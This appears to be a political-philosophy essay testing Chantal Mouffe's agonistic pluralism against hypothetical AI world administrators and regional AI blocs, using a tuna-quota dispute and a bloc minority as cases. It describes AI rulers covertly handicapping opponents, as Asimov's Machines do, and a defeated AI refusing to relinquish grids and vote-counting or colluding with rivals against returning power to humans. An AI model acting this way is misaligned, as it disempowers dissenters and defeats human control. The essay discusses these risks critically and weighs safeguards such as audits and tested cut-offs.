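In her 2009 article, Mouffe says that a liberal democracy needs a "splitting of the summit", a phrase she takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. *Political System*, an entry in the lexicon *Unlocking Luhmann*, explains that someone in every political system has to make decisions that bind everyone. In a democracy, the top of the system divides into a government, which holds the offices, and an opposition, which does not. Because the two can change places, everybody can see that other people with other programmes could be in charge. Without an opposition, the system becomes a dictatorship.

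Mouffe puts the emphasis on a real choice between policies, which two parties that agree about the economy do not give voters.

Letting the fishers appeal would not create an opposition, because they would only be asking the administrator, or someone it answers to, to reconsider one ruling. Consulting them would not create one either, because the administrator would decide what to do with their answers. Mouffe borrows a related distinction from the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, who contrasts government with "governance", which coordinates solutions to particular problems and treats those affected as a population to manage instead of a people who decide. An AI that consulted every harbour before setting a quota might be very good at governance and still have no opposition. If there were an opposition, the fishers could obey the current quota while campaigning for a different one.

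This is difficult to use as a test for a world order for two reasons. Mouffe developed it for liberal democracies, and in the same article she approvingly reports the view that governments of national unity might suit some African countries better than competing parties. Such a government does not split the summit into government and opposition, so she can't insist that every legitimate order must. She can still ask how the losers in a world order could change its direction.

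A split summit also helps only people with some chance of winning. Tuna fishers are a tiny part of humanity and could lose every worldwide vote for a century. They would need allies, or a rule that gave minorities more weight than their numbers alone would.

### What an appeal can and cannot challenge

Most research on contesting algorithms concerns appeals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. This definition applies to decisions that have already been made.

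*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestability from "recourse". Someone who contests a decision thinks it is wrong, while someone who seeks recourse accepts that it is correct and wants to know how to get a different result. For example, a bank might offer recourse by telling a rejected applicant that she would get the loan if she first paid off her credit card.

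The fishing region fits neither description very well. It accepts the calculation, so it has no error to report. It also doesn't want advice on qualifying for a larger quota, because it rejects the aim the quota serves.

A good appeal procedure would still be valuable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that regulators and researchers concentrate on explaining decisions and neglect the other things people need to challenge them: access to evidence, a forum, clear standards and a remedy that works. A forum with unrealistic standards or no remedies fails even if anyone may use it. Meeting these requirements would help the region a good deal if the administrator had miscounted the tuna.

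*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for an impartial "second look", with an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. But the fishers object to the declared terms themselves. If the administrator has announced that it will maximise the long-run catch, an honest reviewer will uphold the quota.

With wider powers, a panel of human judges could overrule the administrator whenever they thought it had given too little weight to a way of life. The fishers might win, but the judges would then be choosing the administrator's aims case by case. People would soon want to know who appointed the judges and how to remove them.

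### Do people accept a ruling more readily if they can appeal?

People tend to think a procedure is fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest its result, according to the research that *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reviews. Having one can also affect whether they accept the decision. They see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it, so the fishers would probably see an appeal against their quota as less fair if the administrator that set the quota heard it.

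Some survey experiments have measured the effect. American respondents read invented cases in which a company's program decided matters such as whether to hire someone or pay an insurance claim, and rated each decision's legitimacy from −100 to +100. When the result was bad for the person concerned, the average rating was −4.1 without any mention of an appeal and 17.9 with a right of appeal to a review board. For good results, the averages were 33.2 and 35.8. The right of appeal therefore roughly halved the gap in ratings between good and bad results.

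An appeal helped much less when the program had used the person's race. Decisions with bad results then averaged −43.6 without an appeal and −33.2 with one. This suggests that an appeal does little to reconcile people to a decision when they reject the grounds for it, though the comparison is loose because racial discrimination is a far graver wrong than preferring fish to fishing villages.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios) tested several forms of appeal against automated decisions to remove social media content. None of them made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy to users than offering no appeal did. Many users wrote appeals that went beyond the decision and questioned the purpose of the moderation or the use of automation. The fishers would probably do the same.

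The findings on human oversight conflict. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, showed each respondent 30 short descriptions of government decisions, from repairing potholes to granting parole. Human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when the system was likely to make significant errors, and it helped most with parole, policing and healthcare. But in the experiments on companies, hiring a professional to oversee the program did not help, and in one version it lowered the rating by 6.5 points compared with telling people that a computer had decided. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an earlier finding that a right to contest decisions made them seem fairer, but no evidence that human oversight did. People may care more about oversight when the state has power over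 them, in which case it would matter a great deal under a world administrator.

People may care more about their own interests than about any procedure. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports a survey in which whether respondents got a good result affected their judgement of fairness more than learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against some groups.

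This research suggests that a right of appeal can make people somewhat more willing to accept decisions that go against them, though it measured opinions instead of obedience, and none of it involved anyone losing a livelihood. An administrator that wanted calm could therefore find appeals attractive even if it had no intention of changing its rulings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that a second look must be "more than theatrical", which is hard to judge from an opinion survey.

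### How Asimov's Machines handle their opponents

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes an order that manages its opponents without answering them. Four Machines, one for each region of the world, run the global economy in the middle of the twenty-first century. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small faults that should not happen, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines, of ignoring their instructions, and he wants to outlaw the group.

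The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that this is unnecessary. The Machines have already allowed for the Society's disobedience and are causing the faults on purpose. Each fault makes an opponent lose a job or some influence and does as little other harm as possible. The Machines are not allowed to harm humanity, and they have concluded that losing them would harm it.

Byerley's plan would have made the Society's members criminals, which is how Mouffe expects a unified world to treat its opponents. Under the Machines, they can go on meeting and complaining, but they will never come close to power, and even an excellent appeals office would not change this.

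An administrator could treat the fishing region in the same way. It might refuse a loan to the cannery whose owner leads the protests, and give a shipping contract to the next port along the coast. It could give a sound reason for each decision, so every appeal would fail. Someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to see that the administrator's opponents were losing more often than chance would explain. Outside auditors would therefore need its complete records.

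Calvin thinks humanity is better off under the Machines, and she has some grounds, since they have ended economic crises and war. But no one ever answers the Society's arguments. If the same thing happened to the fishers, they would not know whether they had lost because they were wrong or because the administrator had quietly weakened them.

### Writing the administrator's aims in public

If the fishers object to the aims, they could help write them. AI companies have tried this on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the result, a method known as Collective Constitutional AI. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules in response. In both cases,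 the company decided what to do with the answers.

The American experiment kept principles that had support across different groups of opinion. This excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and an opposing one that put individual liberty first. That is a sensible way for a chatbot to avoid taking sides. But the tuna dispute is about this sort of choice, and a global administrator would have to take a side when it set the quota.

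The drafters might agree on a clause such as "protect the oceans and respect traditional communities". Everyone, including the fishers, could sign it, and the administrator would then decide what it meant. For a conflictual consensus, the fishers would also need some chance of making their own interpretation prevail.

A right to amend the constitution would let opponents replace the administrator's aims, provided the administrator had to obey the amendments. Voters could, for example, require it to put fishing communities ahead of the size of the catch. A separate court would have to interpret the amendments, because an administrator that interpreted its own limits could read them so narrowly that they barely constrained it.

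### Rival systems competing for office

The design closest to a split summit would have AI systems compete for office. Every five years, the world's voters would choose between systems with different published aims. One system might aim for the quickest recovery of fish stocks, and another might aim to keep existing communities alive even if that reduced the catch. The losing system would become the official opposition. It would have access to the same data and would publish the ruling it would have made in each important case.

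This would do more for the fishers than an appeal. They could show the world a worked-out alternative to the quota, with its costs, and look for allies in other places the administrator's aims had harmed. It might also ease a problem Rost raises, that people cannot effectively challenge a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. A rival of similar ability could examine the ruling and explain what the administrator had left out.

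The competition could easily be a sham. Haslett and colleagues found that American and Chinese models gave similar answers about values, so a ballot listing several developers might offer little choice. Two systems that both aimed for the largest long-run catch and differed only in the accuracy of their forecasts would be competitors in Mouffe's sense, but not adversaries. The power to decide which systems may stand would therefore be very important, and the administrator in office should not have it.

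The winner would also have to be able to take over. A defeated administrator might still run the payment systems, the power grids and perhaps the machines that counted the votes. Human governments sometimes refuse to leave, but they need soldiers and officials to stay in power, and these people can change sides. People would need a way to cut the old system off from its controls, and they would have to test it regularly so that voters knew in advance that it worked. The two systems might also cooperate against any proposal to return power to humans.

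Frequent changes could do serious harm. If one administrator halved the catch for four years and its successor restored it, the fishers would have suffered and the tuna might still collapse. Democracies face this problem with long projects, and they often handle it by making a policy hard to reverse. Doing the same here would take away some of the choice the election was supposed to provide.

### More power for regions, less for the administrator

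The fishing region might not need to win a world election if the administrator decided fewer things. The administrator could deal only with problems that cross regional borders and leave the rest to the regions. It might set the lowest safe level for the tuna stock and let the regions negotiate how much each would catch. The fishing region could then pay others to take a smaller share for a while, or accept a smaller catch in return for help with its schools and boats.

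Leaving room for opposition is easier in some disputes than in others. A region can choose its own school timetable without affecting anyone else, but its tuna catch affects every region that fishes the same stock. If the stock can survive only if the world catch is halved, fishers can bargain only over how to divide what remains. But if a slower recovery would also be safe, the global administrator would not need to insist on the fastest one.

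Somebody has to decide which matters are global. A very capable administrator could find cross-border effects almost everywhere, since a school timetable affects traffic, which affects energy use, which affects the climate. If the administrator made this decision itself, the thin global layer would probably take on more powers. The regions' voters could use a body like Falk and Strauss's parliament to keep the administrator within its limits, which might be a more useful role for that body than governing.

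Autonomy can also leave people unprotected from their own regional rulers. Falk and Strauss observe that a single town in a democratic country can hardly become a dictatorship, because its residents also belong to larger democratic bodies. A dissident in the fishing region who wanted to protect the tuna might need the global layer's protection as much as the fishers needed protection from that layer. A guaranteed right to move between regions would give individuals a partial exit, though moving inland would not help someone who wanted to keep fishing. Mouffe's alternative of fully separate regional powers would give the fishers more distance from a world ruler but no shared authority to appeal to.

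### A mandate that runs out

Another way to protect a minority is to make the administrator's authority expire, for example after 15 years unless two thirds of the world's regions vote to renew it. If opponents had to agree on removing the administrator, it could stay in power by keeping them divided. With an expiry date, they would only have to withhold their votes for renewal.

In a world of 90 regions, 31 refusals would be enough to end the mandate. The fishers could look for 30 other regions with grievances and offer to support them in return. They would not have to convince most of humanity that tuna villages matter. The administrator would also have a reason to offer a better compromise on the quota before the vote.

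A region could abuse this power by threatening to vote no unless it received favours. If the mandate ended, boats might also rush to catch the remaining tuna on the day the quota lapsed, so existing rulings would have to remain in force while human agencies took over.

Those agencies would need people who still knew how to manage fisheries, payments and power supplies without the administrator. The world would have to pay and train them for many years, even when this seemed a waste of money. If it stopped, the renewal vote would become a formality, because no one would dare to vote no. Goertzel's AI nanny also has an end date, but nobody votes on what follows it.

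A global AI order that combined an expiry date with elections between rival systems would come fairly close to what Mouffe wants from a democracy. Neither is enough alone, because an expiry date does not supply an alternative programme and an election does not protect permanent minorities. Mouffe is therefore wrong if she means that a single world order could never have a legitimate opposition. But her objection still applies to an administrator that nobody could remove, however many appeals it heard.

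Even this arrangement might not save the fishing region. If the mandate had 12 years left to run, the harbours would be empty before the vote, and no new administrator could bring back a trade that people had stopped teaching. The region might need the power to suspend a ruling for two years while it sought allies or compensation, but a two-year delay could be too long for a tuna stock near collapse.

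## Would regional AI orders be pluralist?

People who could not wait for the next vote on a world administrator might prefer to live under a different AI, and Mouffe's remedy would give them that chance. In *On the Political*, she writes that the only conceivable way to end the world's dependence on a single power is to "pluralize" hegemony. She does not hope to get rid of hegemony, because she thinks every order is hegemonic.

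Mouffe imagined a few large regional units with different cultures and values, none of them strong enough to put itself above the law. She took China's rise as evidence that such a world was already forming, and saw smaller signs of it in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, and ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian countries.

The units could disagree about democracy itself. In her 2009 article, Mouffe argues that liberalism and democracy came together in the West through a particular history and could have combined differently or not at all. Another region might keep rule by the people but value community more than individual liberty, or might never separate religion from government. One of her examples is Noah Feldman's account of an Islamic democracy, in which an elected legislature would enact the sharia and, in some versions, Islamic judges would review its laws.

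Mouffe's pluralist view of human rights draws on the philosopher Raimundo Panikkar, who asked what function these rights serve in the West and whether something else serves the same function in other cultures. He thought that in the West they are the basic test of whether a society respects human dignity. Another culture might have a test that does not treat a person as an individual with claims against society.

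If an old woman needs a risky operation, one region's AI might ask her alone and tell her children nothing without her consent. Another region's AI might treat the decision as the family's and ask all of them together. Both regions recognize the woman's dignity. A single world administrator could allow both practices, but it could also later ban one of them everywhere. In Mouffe's multipolar world, no region could make that decision for the others.

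Because the regions would have no shared political values to argue about, Mouffe says she is only pointing out similarities between her model of democracy and a multipolar world, not strictly applying the model. She accepts that some regions would not be democratic, and calls China "certainly not a democracy", but she still prefers a mixture of regimes to a unipolar world. Her world would be pluralist in that several orders would exist side by side, but people inside each one might have no lawful way to oppose it.

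### Schmitt's large spaces

Mouffe found the idea of a multipolar world in Schmitt. She says that in a 1952 article he considered three ways the Cold War might end. One side could win and impose its system everywhere. The United States could preside over a new balance. Or the world could divide into several independent blocs, which would balance one another under a new kind of international law. Schmitt wanted the third outcome, but thought it much more likely that a single system would spread across the world and be falsely presented as universal.

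Schmitt had worked out an earlier version under the Nazis. Elden, in *Reading Schmitt geopolitically*, traces it to a lecture Schmitt gave in April 1939, two weeks after Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Schmitt argued that international law should recognise a *Großraum*, or "large space", an area bigger than a single state, in which outside powers had no right to intervene. His model was the Monroe Doctrine, in which the United States declared the Americas off-limits to European powers. A leading state, the *Reich*, would dominate each space. In practice, Elden points out, Germany annexed some countries in its space, occupied others, and subjugated others that remained nominally independent.

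Barder (2005), in *The international legal thought of Carl Schmitt*, is more sympathetic. He distinguishes the large space from *Lebensraum*, the doctrine that Germans needed more land because of a racial struggle. Each of Schmitt's spaces was centred on a political idea, as when the early Monroe Doctrine set republics against European monarchies. Barder thinks blocs that respected one another's spheres could restore limits on war. Elden agrees that Schmitt's argument did not explicitly depend on race. But Schmitt's principle would still have denied the smaller countries outside help, whatever the reason for their subjection.

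Mouffe's proposal does not require a ban on outside help. But she expects a "plurality of hegemonic powers" and says little about the countries next to them. Barder notes that the Monroe Doctrine began as a barrier against intervention and that the United States later used it to justify its own interventions.

Mouffe also draws on the Italian philosopher Massimo Cacciari, who proposes a gentler version of the multipolar world. He wants the great cultural regions to form a federation in which each recognises the full autonomy of the others. He warns that forcing the Islamic world to modernise on Western lines would multiply local conflicts and feed terrorism. But a federation needs some common law, so the regions would have to agree on more than each other's autonomy.

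### Who could run an AI order of their own?

Before Schmitt used the word *Großraum*, economists used it for large areas that would share their gas and electricity supply. A regional AI order would also depend on a supply network. Benjamin Bratton, an American theorist of computing and politics, uses the phrase "hemispherical stacks" to describe how worldwide computing is dividing into regional systems. Each stack runs from mines and power stations through data centres to the apps on people's phones.

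A bloc does not need to own every layer, but each one it leaves to foreigners gives them some power over it.

| What the bloc uses | What a foreign supplier could do |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Stop selling them; existing data centres would keep running, but the bloc could not easily expand or replace them |
| A closed model, which runs on its owner's computers | Change how it behaves, or cut the bloc off at once |
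| An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | Stop releasing better versions, but not take back the old one |
| Foreign data centres holding public records | Refuse access, or hand the records to another government |

The chip industry makes full independence very difficult. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan, so even the United States depends on factories on an island that China claims. To print the finest circuits, TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. China has responded by building up its own chip industry.

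In July 2025, the American government's AI Action Plan proposed exporting complete packages of American hardware, models and software to allies, and China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese companies have released many strong open-weight models, which other countries can run without asking permission. The strongest closed models have generally stayed ahead of the open ones, so a country that wants independence often has to accept a weaker system.

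The European Union has more power to restrict AI than to build it. It can forbid a use of AI throughout a market of about 450 million people, and foreign companies that want to sell there have to comply. But Europe rents most of its cloud computing from American companies. If a supplier withdrew rather than comply, European governments would have to replace a service that their hospitals and tax offices relied on.

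Many governments have tried to reduce this dependence through "sovereign AI" programmes. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model whose training data they documented in detail. They trained it on a Swiss supercomputer, but with Nvidia's chips. Singapore's SEA-LION models, which serve Southeast Asian languages, have been built on open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Both projects give their countries more control than renting a closed model would, because nobody abroad can switch the models off. The countries would still find it hard to build the next generation if foreign companies stopped supplying chips or open models.

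Outside the United States and China, the situation looks more like Schmitt's second outcome than his third. Countries can choose their own rules and adapt their own models, but they mostly do so within a system that other powers supply.

### Different flags on the same machine

Independence would not make the blocs pluralist if they all used it in the same way. Mouffe wants a politically strong Europe, but not one that merely competes with the United States for leadership of the same kind of globalisation. By that standard, a European AI company that beat its American rivals at their own business would add a competitor without widening the choice between kinds of society.

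Barder compares Schmitt's large spaces with the three super-states in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are always at war, and none of them can conquer the others. Barder quotes Orwell's statement that they "are not divided by any genuine ideological difference". Their world is multipolar, but life is much the same in all three.

Official statements about AI suggest that today's powers do differ. Chinese rules of 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". EU legislators justified the AI Act of 2024 largely on the basis of fundamental rights, and banned practices such as social scoring. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Mouffe would probably be most suspicious of Trump's order, because a government that calls its standard neutral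 makes it harder to see what its opponents object to. The Chinese rules state their doctrine openly, though Chinese citizens have far less freedom to argue against it.

The models differ less than the statements do. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answered questions about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. Developers everywhere train on much of the same internet text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. A bloc could own its chips, data centres and model and still have imported most of the model's values without noticing.

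But similar models could still produce different societies. Two blocs could install identical copies of one model and give them different orders. One bloc could tell its copy to follow the patient's wishes about an operation, and the other to seek the family's agreement. If both copies obeyed, the blocs' hospitals would work differently. The blocs would be less likely to differ on matters that no order covered, because the copies would then fall back on their shared values.

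Conversely, five blocs might build five unrelated systems but tell all of them to maximise economic growth, because each bloc feared falling behind. The systems would then recommend many of the same policies for the same reasons. A better test of pluralism than the models' origin would be whether the blocs' systems rule differently on a question that divides their peoples, and whether each bloc's people can change the ruling.

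The philosopher Yuk Hui thinks the variety has to extend to the technology itself. In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), he examines Schmitt's large space alongside Hegel's theory of the state, and looks for a way of living together that goes beyond nation states and larger versions of them. He argues for "technodiversity", in which different cultures develop technologies from their own ways of understanding the world. On this view, a bloc that gave a standard chatbot local opinions would change very little. It might instead decide that no machine should rule on inheritance, or build one that could only help neighbours negotiate. Competing blocs would find Hui's standard hard to meet, since a government that fears its rivals will be reluctant to give up whatever seems to make them strong.

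### Fewer dissenters, with less chance of winning

Dividing the world can reduce the number of people who live under values they reject. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people want patients to decide about their own operations, and 40 want families to decide. Under one order that follows the majority, 40 people live with a rule they reject. Now suppose there are two blocs:

| | Want patients to decide | Want families to decide | Live under a rule they reject |
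|---|---|---|---|
| One world order | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| First bloc | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Second bloc | 5 | 35 | 5 |

The number of dissenters falls from 40 to 10. This is probably the best argument for regional orders, and it holds even if no bloc tolerates opposition. But it depends on where people live. If the two groups were spread evenly, each bloc would have 30 people on one side and 20 on the other, and 40 people would still live under a rule they rejected.

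The remaining dissenters would also have less chance of winning. People who wanted families to decide made up 40 per cent of the world and might have changed its rule with a few more allies, but they make up about 8 per cent of the first bloc. A bloc united by culture could also more easily call them disloyal, since it exists to protect the values they reject.

### A minority inside a bloc

In a hypothetical bloc of 600 million, a people of two million have their own language and religion, and religious elders decide their inheritance disputes. The bloc's AI runs the schools and the civil courts. It closes the schools that teach in the minority's language because children taught in the bloc's main language earn a fifth more as adults. It also stops enforcing the elders' decisions because it applies one inheritance law to everyone.

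The bloc's AI would rule these people as completely as a global administrator would. They could not appeal to a higher court, because Mouffe's world has no authority above the blocs, so everything she says about the lack of legitimate channels applies to them. Her causal claim may even fit a bloc better than it fits the world, since the evidence that excluded groups are more likely to rebel comes from separate states, and a centrally run bloc would be much like a very large state.

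The minority would still have some advantages over a people in the same position under a global administrator. It would make up one in 300 of its bloc's population instead of about one in 4,000 of the world's. Its exiles could publish books in the old language abroad, and teachers could broadcast lessons across the border. Another bloc might take up its cause. This outside help depends on what the blocs allow, however. If they adopted Schmitt's ban on intervention, a foreign government that supported the lessons could be breaking international law, and the home bloc's AI could block the broadcasts.

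Mouffe's view of minorities would only partly help this people. In *On the Political*, she distinguishes demands to have customs recognised, many of which she would accept, from demands for a separate legal system, which she generally rejects except in special cases such as indigenous peoples. Her example of a separate legal system is the Ottoman Empire's millet system, under which Muslims, Christians and Jews governed themselves and could impose restrictive religious laws on their own members. She thinks this arrangement is incompatible with equal citizenship. In a democratic bloc, she might support the minority's schools, but she would probably not let the elders' law override the common one.

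Dividing power into smaller units always leaves someone in the minority within the smallest unit. Suppose a daughter in a minority community would inherit half her parents' farm under the bloc's law and nothing under the community elders' law. If the AI handed control of inheritance back to the elders, she would face an order with no outlet for dissent.

Mouffe therefore wants several legal orders among the blocs but only one inside each democratic bloc. She can defend the difference because she thinks humanity is not a single political community. But whether a group can keep its own laws then depends heavily on where the borders between blocs fall. If the two million people had happened to form their own bloc, she would tell outsiders to respect their way of settling inheritances, but as citizens of a larger democracy they would have to give it up.

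Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and several colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI designers should build more of the variety inside societies. They doubt that rational people would agree on one ethics even under ideal conditions, and they want designers to plan for lasting disagreement. Communities would adapt AI systems to their own norms, and many overlapping bodies would share in governing those systems. Under their proposal, the minority could run schools in its own language with its own version of the AI, while the bloc kept control of roads and defence.

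This might suit the minority better than Mouffe's regional units would. It is close to her theory in treating conflict as permanent, but further from it in how much variety it would permit within one society. It also leaves the daughter's problem unsolved, because someone must decide which norms a community may adapt. If the bloc's central AI decides, it could take back control of the schools whenever its estimates of future earnings changed.

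### What a right to leave would add

If the bloc lets anyone emigrate, parents who care most about the language can take their children elsewhere, and the daughter can escape if the elders win. The bloc's rulers also have a reason to compromise, at least if they need the minority's doctors and engineers.

A right to leave is of little use to people who have nowhere to go. If a neighbouring bloc admitted 20,000 of these people a year, moving all two million would take a century, even with no births. The young and skilled would probably go first. Those who stayed would have fewer teachers and less political influence. An AI might encourage the most active campaigners to leave if that were the easiest way to end the dispute.

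The families who left might also find no school in their language in the neighbouring bloc, if its AI had made the same calculation about earnings. Leaving helps people only when the other orders are different, so a right to leave would offer much less if the systems were nearly identical.

The minority's whole territory might instead join the neighbouring bloc. Everyone could then keep their homes, and the minority's language might survive. But the residents who speak the old bloc's main language would become the new minority. The old bloc would also lose land and perhaps a border defence, so it would have much stronger reasons to resist than if a few families emigrated.

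Even an individual's right to move between blocs requires the blocs to cooperate. The new bloc has to admit people, and the old one has to release their school records, pensions and medical histories. If the old bloc's AI could mark an emigrant as a criminal in a shared database, the emigrant might be stuck at the border. The blocs would have to agree on what counted as a crime, or at least on which accusations they would ignore.

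An agreement that guaranteed a right to emigrate would not be culturally neutral. In her 2009 article, Mouffe cites the philosopher François Jullien, who thinks the idea of rights favours freeing people from their surroundings over keeping them part of a community. A right to emigrate frees people in this way. A bloc that valued community might object that every family that left made life harder for those who stayed, and in a small community this objection has some force. But a bloc that has to stop its people from leaving cannot easily claim that they share its values.

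### Do the blocs need a shared morality?

Thaler argues that Mouffe's blocs need common rules for their conflicts, just as adversaries do within a country. Otherwise, the blocs are in a state of nature and may attack one another whenever it suits them. But if Mouffe accepts such rules, she accepts a modest form of the universalism she rejects. Thaler also asks who would decide which powers could join the order and what behaviour would exclude them.

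Thaler proposes human rights as the common standard, though he does not claim that anyone discovered them from a neutral standpoint. He thinks people will always dispute what counts as a human right, but once they reach a provisional settlement, they can treat it as fixed when they argue about other things. If Mouffe lets every bloc reinterpret the standard, nobody can use it to hold a bloc to account. Thaler adds that her preference for adversaries over enemies is itself a moral judgement.

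Mouffe's best reply is that blocs can cooperate for practical reasons. She accepts Bobbio's first pact, in which states agree on rules, and rejects only the second, in which they submit to a judge. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, although each thought the other's political system deeply wrong. Because both would suffer from blackouts, two AI blocs could likewise agree to keep their systems out of each other's power grids without considering each other's way of life legitimate.

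Mouffe also grants that the world needs institutions to regulate relations between the regions, provided they leave room for different models. Panikkar's method gives her a way to keep some common ground. The regions could all promise to protect human dignity and argue about what that requires, much as parties in a democracy argue about equality.

This reply works fairly well for relations between blocs but badly for the two million people, because practical agreements protect those who can retaliate if others break them. A neighbouring bloc has a reason to honour a treaty with the minority's rulers, but no similar reason to honour a promise to the minority, which has no army and no AI. The promise to respect dignity would not help them much either if their own bloc could define dignity as higher earnings.

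Thaler is therefore right about the need for a minimal morality, though the people inside the blocs need it more than the blocs do. It might require only that every bloc let people leave, admit a fair share of those who have left other blocs, and not punish people for criticizing its system. These rules would still allow one hospital's AI to ask the patient and another's to ask the family. Mouffe could accept them as a political settlement that blocs might reopen, but she would have to drop her claim that only practical agreements are possible.

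### Shelter for autocrats

Two critics think talk of a multipolar world already does harm. César Eduardo Santos (2024), in *¿Pluralizar la hegemonía o alimentar el conflicto?*, distinguishes two proposals in Mouffe's work and rejects both. The first is for regional blocs to balance the United States, and the second is for people to accept several forms of democracy as legitimate.

Against the first, Santos argues that Russia and China want to replace the institutions of the liberal order with ones that reduce Western influence, rather than coexist with a Western pole. He cites the invasion of Ukraine and Chinese military exercises near Taiwan. Mouffe could answer that she predicted less dangerous conflicts, not an end to conflict. But Santos's examples should trouble anyone who expects a bloc to be content with its own region, because in both cases a large power claims a smaller neighbour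 for its sphere and many of the people concerned disagree.

Santos's second argument questions whether Mouffe is consistent. The agonism she wants within a democracy depends on parliaments, parties, individual liberty and equality before the law. If she then accepts "other" democracies that lack these things, Santos says, she has accepted exclusion and is thinking only with Schmitt, though she had promised to think with Schmitt against Schmitt.

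Mouffe can reply that Santos has merged two kinds of pluralism, one within a liberal democracy and the other between societies that have built their institutions on different values. Someone can demand an opposition in Spain without claiming a right to install one in China. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it does not help people in a bloc without an opposition, and Mouffe has argued that people in that situation tend to turn violent.

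Kavita Krishnan, a Marxist feminist activist, makes a similar charge from the left in *Multipolarity, the Mantra of Authoritarianism* (The India Forum, 2022). She criticizes the Indian and international left and does not mention Mouffe. She had recently left an Indian communist party after three decades because she thought its support for Ukraine was half-hearted. One of its leaders had written that a multipolar world would help progressive movements whatever the "internal character" of the competing powers. Krishnan thinks this argument gives despots a respectable language for attacking democracy.

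Her evidence includes a joint statement that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. They said that each nation could choose the forms of democracy that suited its traditions, and that only a country's own people could decide whether their state was democratic. She also cites a 2021 Chinese government paper that presented human rights as a matter of welfare and happiness and left out the right to question the government or organise against it. Under this definition, she argues, officials could describe the camps for Uyghur Muslims as good government.

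The resemblance to Mouffe is uncomfortable, because she ends her 2009 article by saying that "those issues should be decided by the people concerned" and that Westerners should not tell others how to organise their societies. She concedes there may be some truth in the charge that authoritarian leaders use "Asian values" to justify their power, but she does not think this makes the values themselves illegitimate.

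She could also reply with an argument from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, whom she cites in *On the Political*. He thinks that Western governments have often used human rights for their own ends, but that oppressed people can also claim rights against their rulers, in terms drawn from their own cultures. A Uyghur who appeals to Islamic ideas of justice is doing this, as is a lower-caste Indian who rejects a caste council's ruling, and neither needs to believe that the West invented justice.

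But the reply works only if such people can speak. Mouffe's rule leaves the decision to "the people concerned", and people cannot decide anything together unless they are allowed to organise and disagree. Her rule therefore contains a universal condition, even though she presents it as a way of avoiding one. A country can meet this condition without copying Western parties or courts, but a government that silences its critics cannot use her argument to defend its form of democracy.

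An AI order would make this condition harder to check. A bloc's rulers could announce that their system had read everyone's messages and found that people were content, and no outsider could repeat the study. The rulers might even believe it, because people who write under surveillance learn to sound satisfied, and a system trained on their messages could misclassify caution as consent. Krishnan describes protesters across China who opposed the government's "zero-Covid" policy and demanded democracy by universal standards. They were also among the people concerned, and no analysis of their earlier messages could have given the government a right to answer for them.

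## Would several AI orders be more peaceful than one?

Under a single AI administrator, the main danger of violence is a revolt against the centre. If several blocs each had their own AI system, two of them might go to war, or each might rush unsafe systems into use for fear that the other would do so first. Mouffe thinks conflicts between regional powers are "less likely" to become antagonistic than conflicts in a world with one imposed model, but she makes no claim about how many people either kind of conflict would kill.

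### A rarer disaster can be the worse one

Suppose that over a century a global administrator has a 30 per cent chance of facing a revolt that kills 1 million people, and a world of several blocs has a 5 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million. These numbers are made up. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives 0.3 million expected deaths under the administrator and 5 million under the blocs.

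War under the blocs is one-sixth as likely as the disaster risked under a single administrator, as Mouffe would hope, but the blocs have about 17 times as many expected deaths. They would have fewer only if the chance of war over a century fell below 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 33,000 each year.

Few forecasters think the world is that safe. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with strong records put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, and nuclear specialists put it at 8 per cent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which is far more than 100 million people. Nobody can check these estimates, but they apply to a world with several nuclear powers, and Mouffe's world would probably have several too.

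Her ranking could hold under different assumptions. No outside power would limit how harshly a global administrator put down a revolt, and some of the deadliest events of the last century happened inside a single state. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people in peacetime. If suppressing the revolt killed 20 million, the single order would have 6 million expected deaths, more than the blocs. But blocs can also face revolts and suppress them brutally, so a fair comparison would have to count those deaths as well as deaths from war.

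Counting deaths also leaves out the harm of a permanent global tyranny that killed few people. Mouffe could reasonably care more about preventing such a tyranny than about reducing the expected number of deaths, but that would be a different argument from the one about violence.

### Have worlds with one great power been more peaceful?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether the number of great powers, which they call polarity, affects the risk of war. In 1964, Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that a world with many powers is safer, because each must divide its attention among several possible enemies. Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that a world with two powers is safer, because each knows whom to watch.

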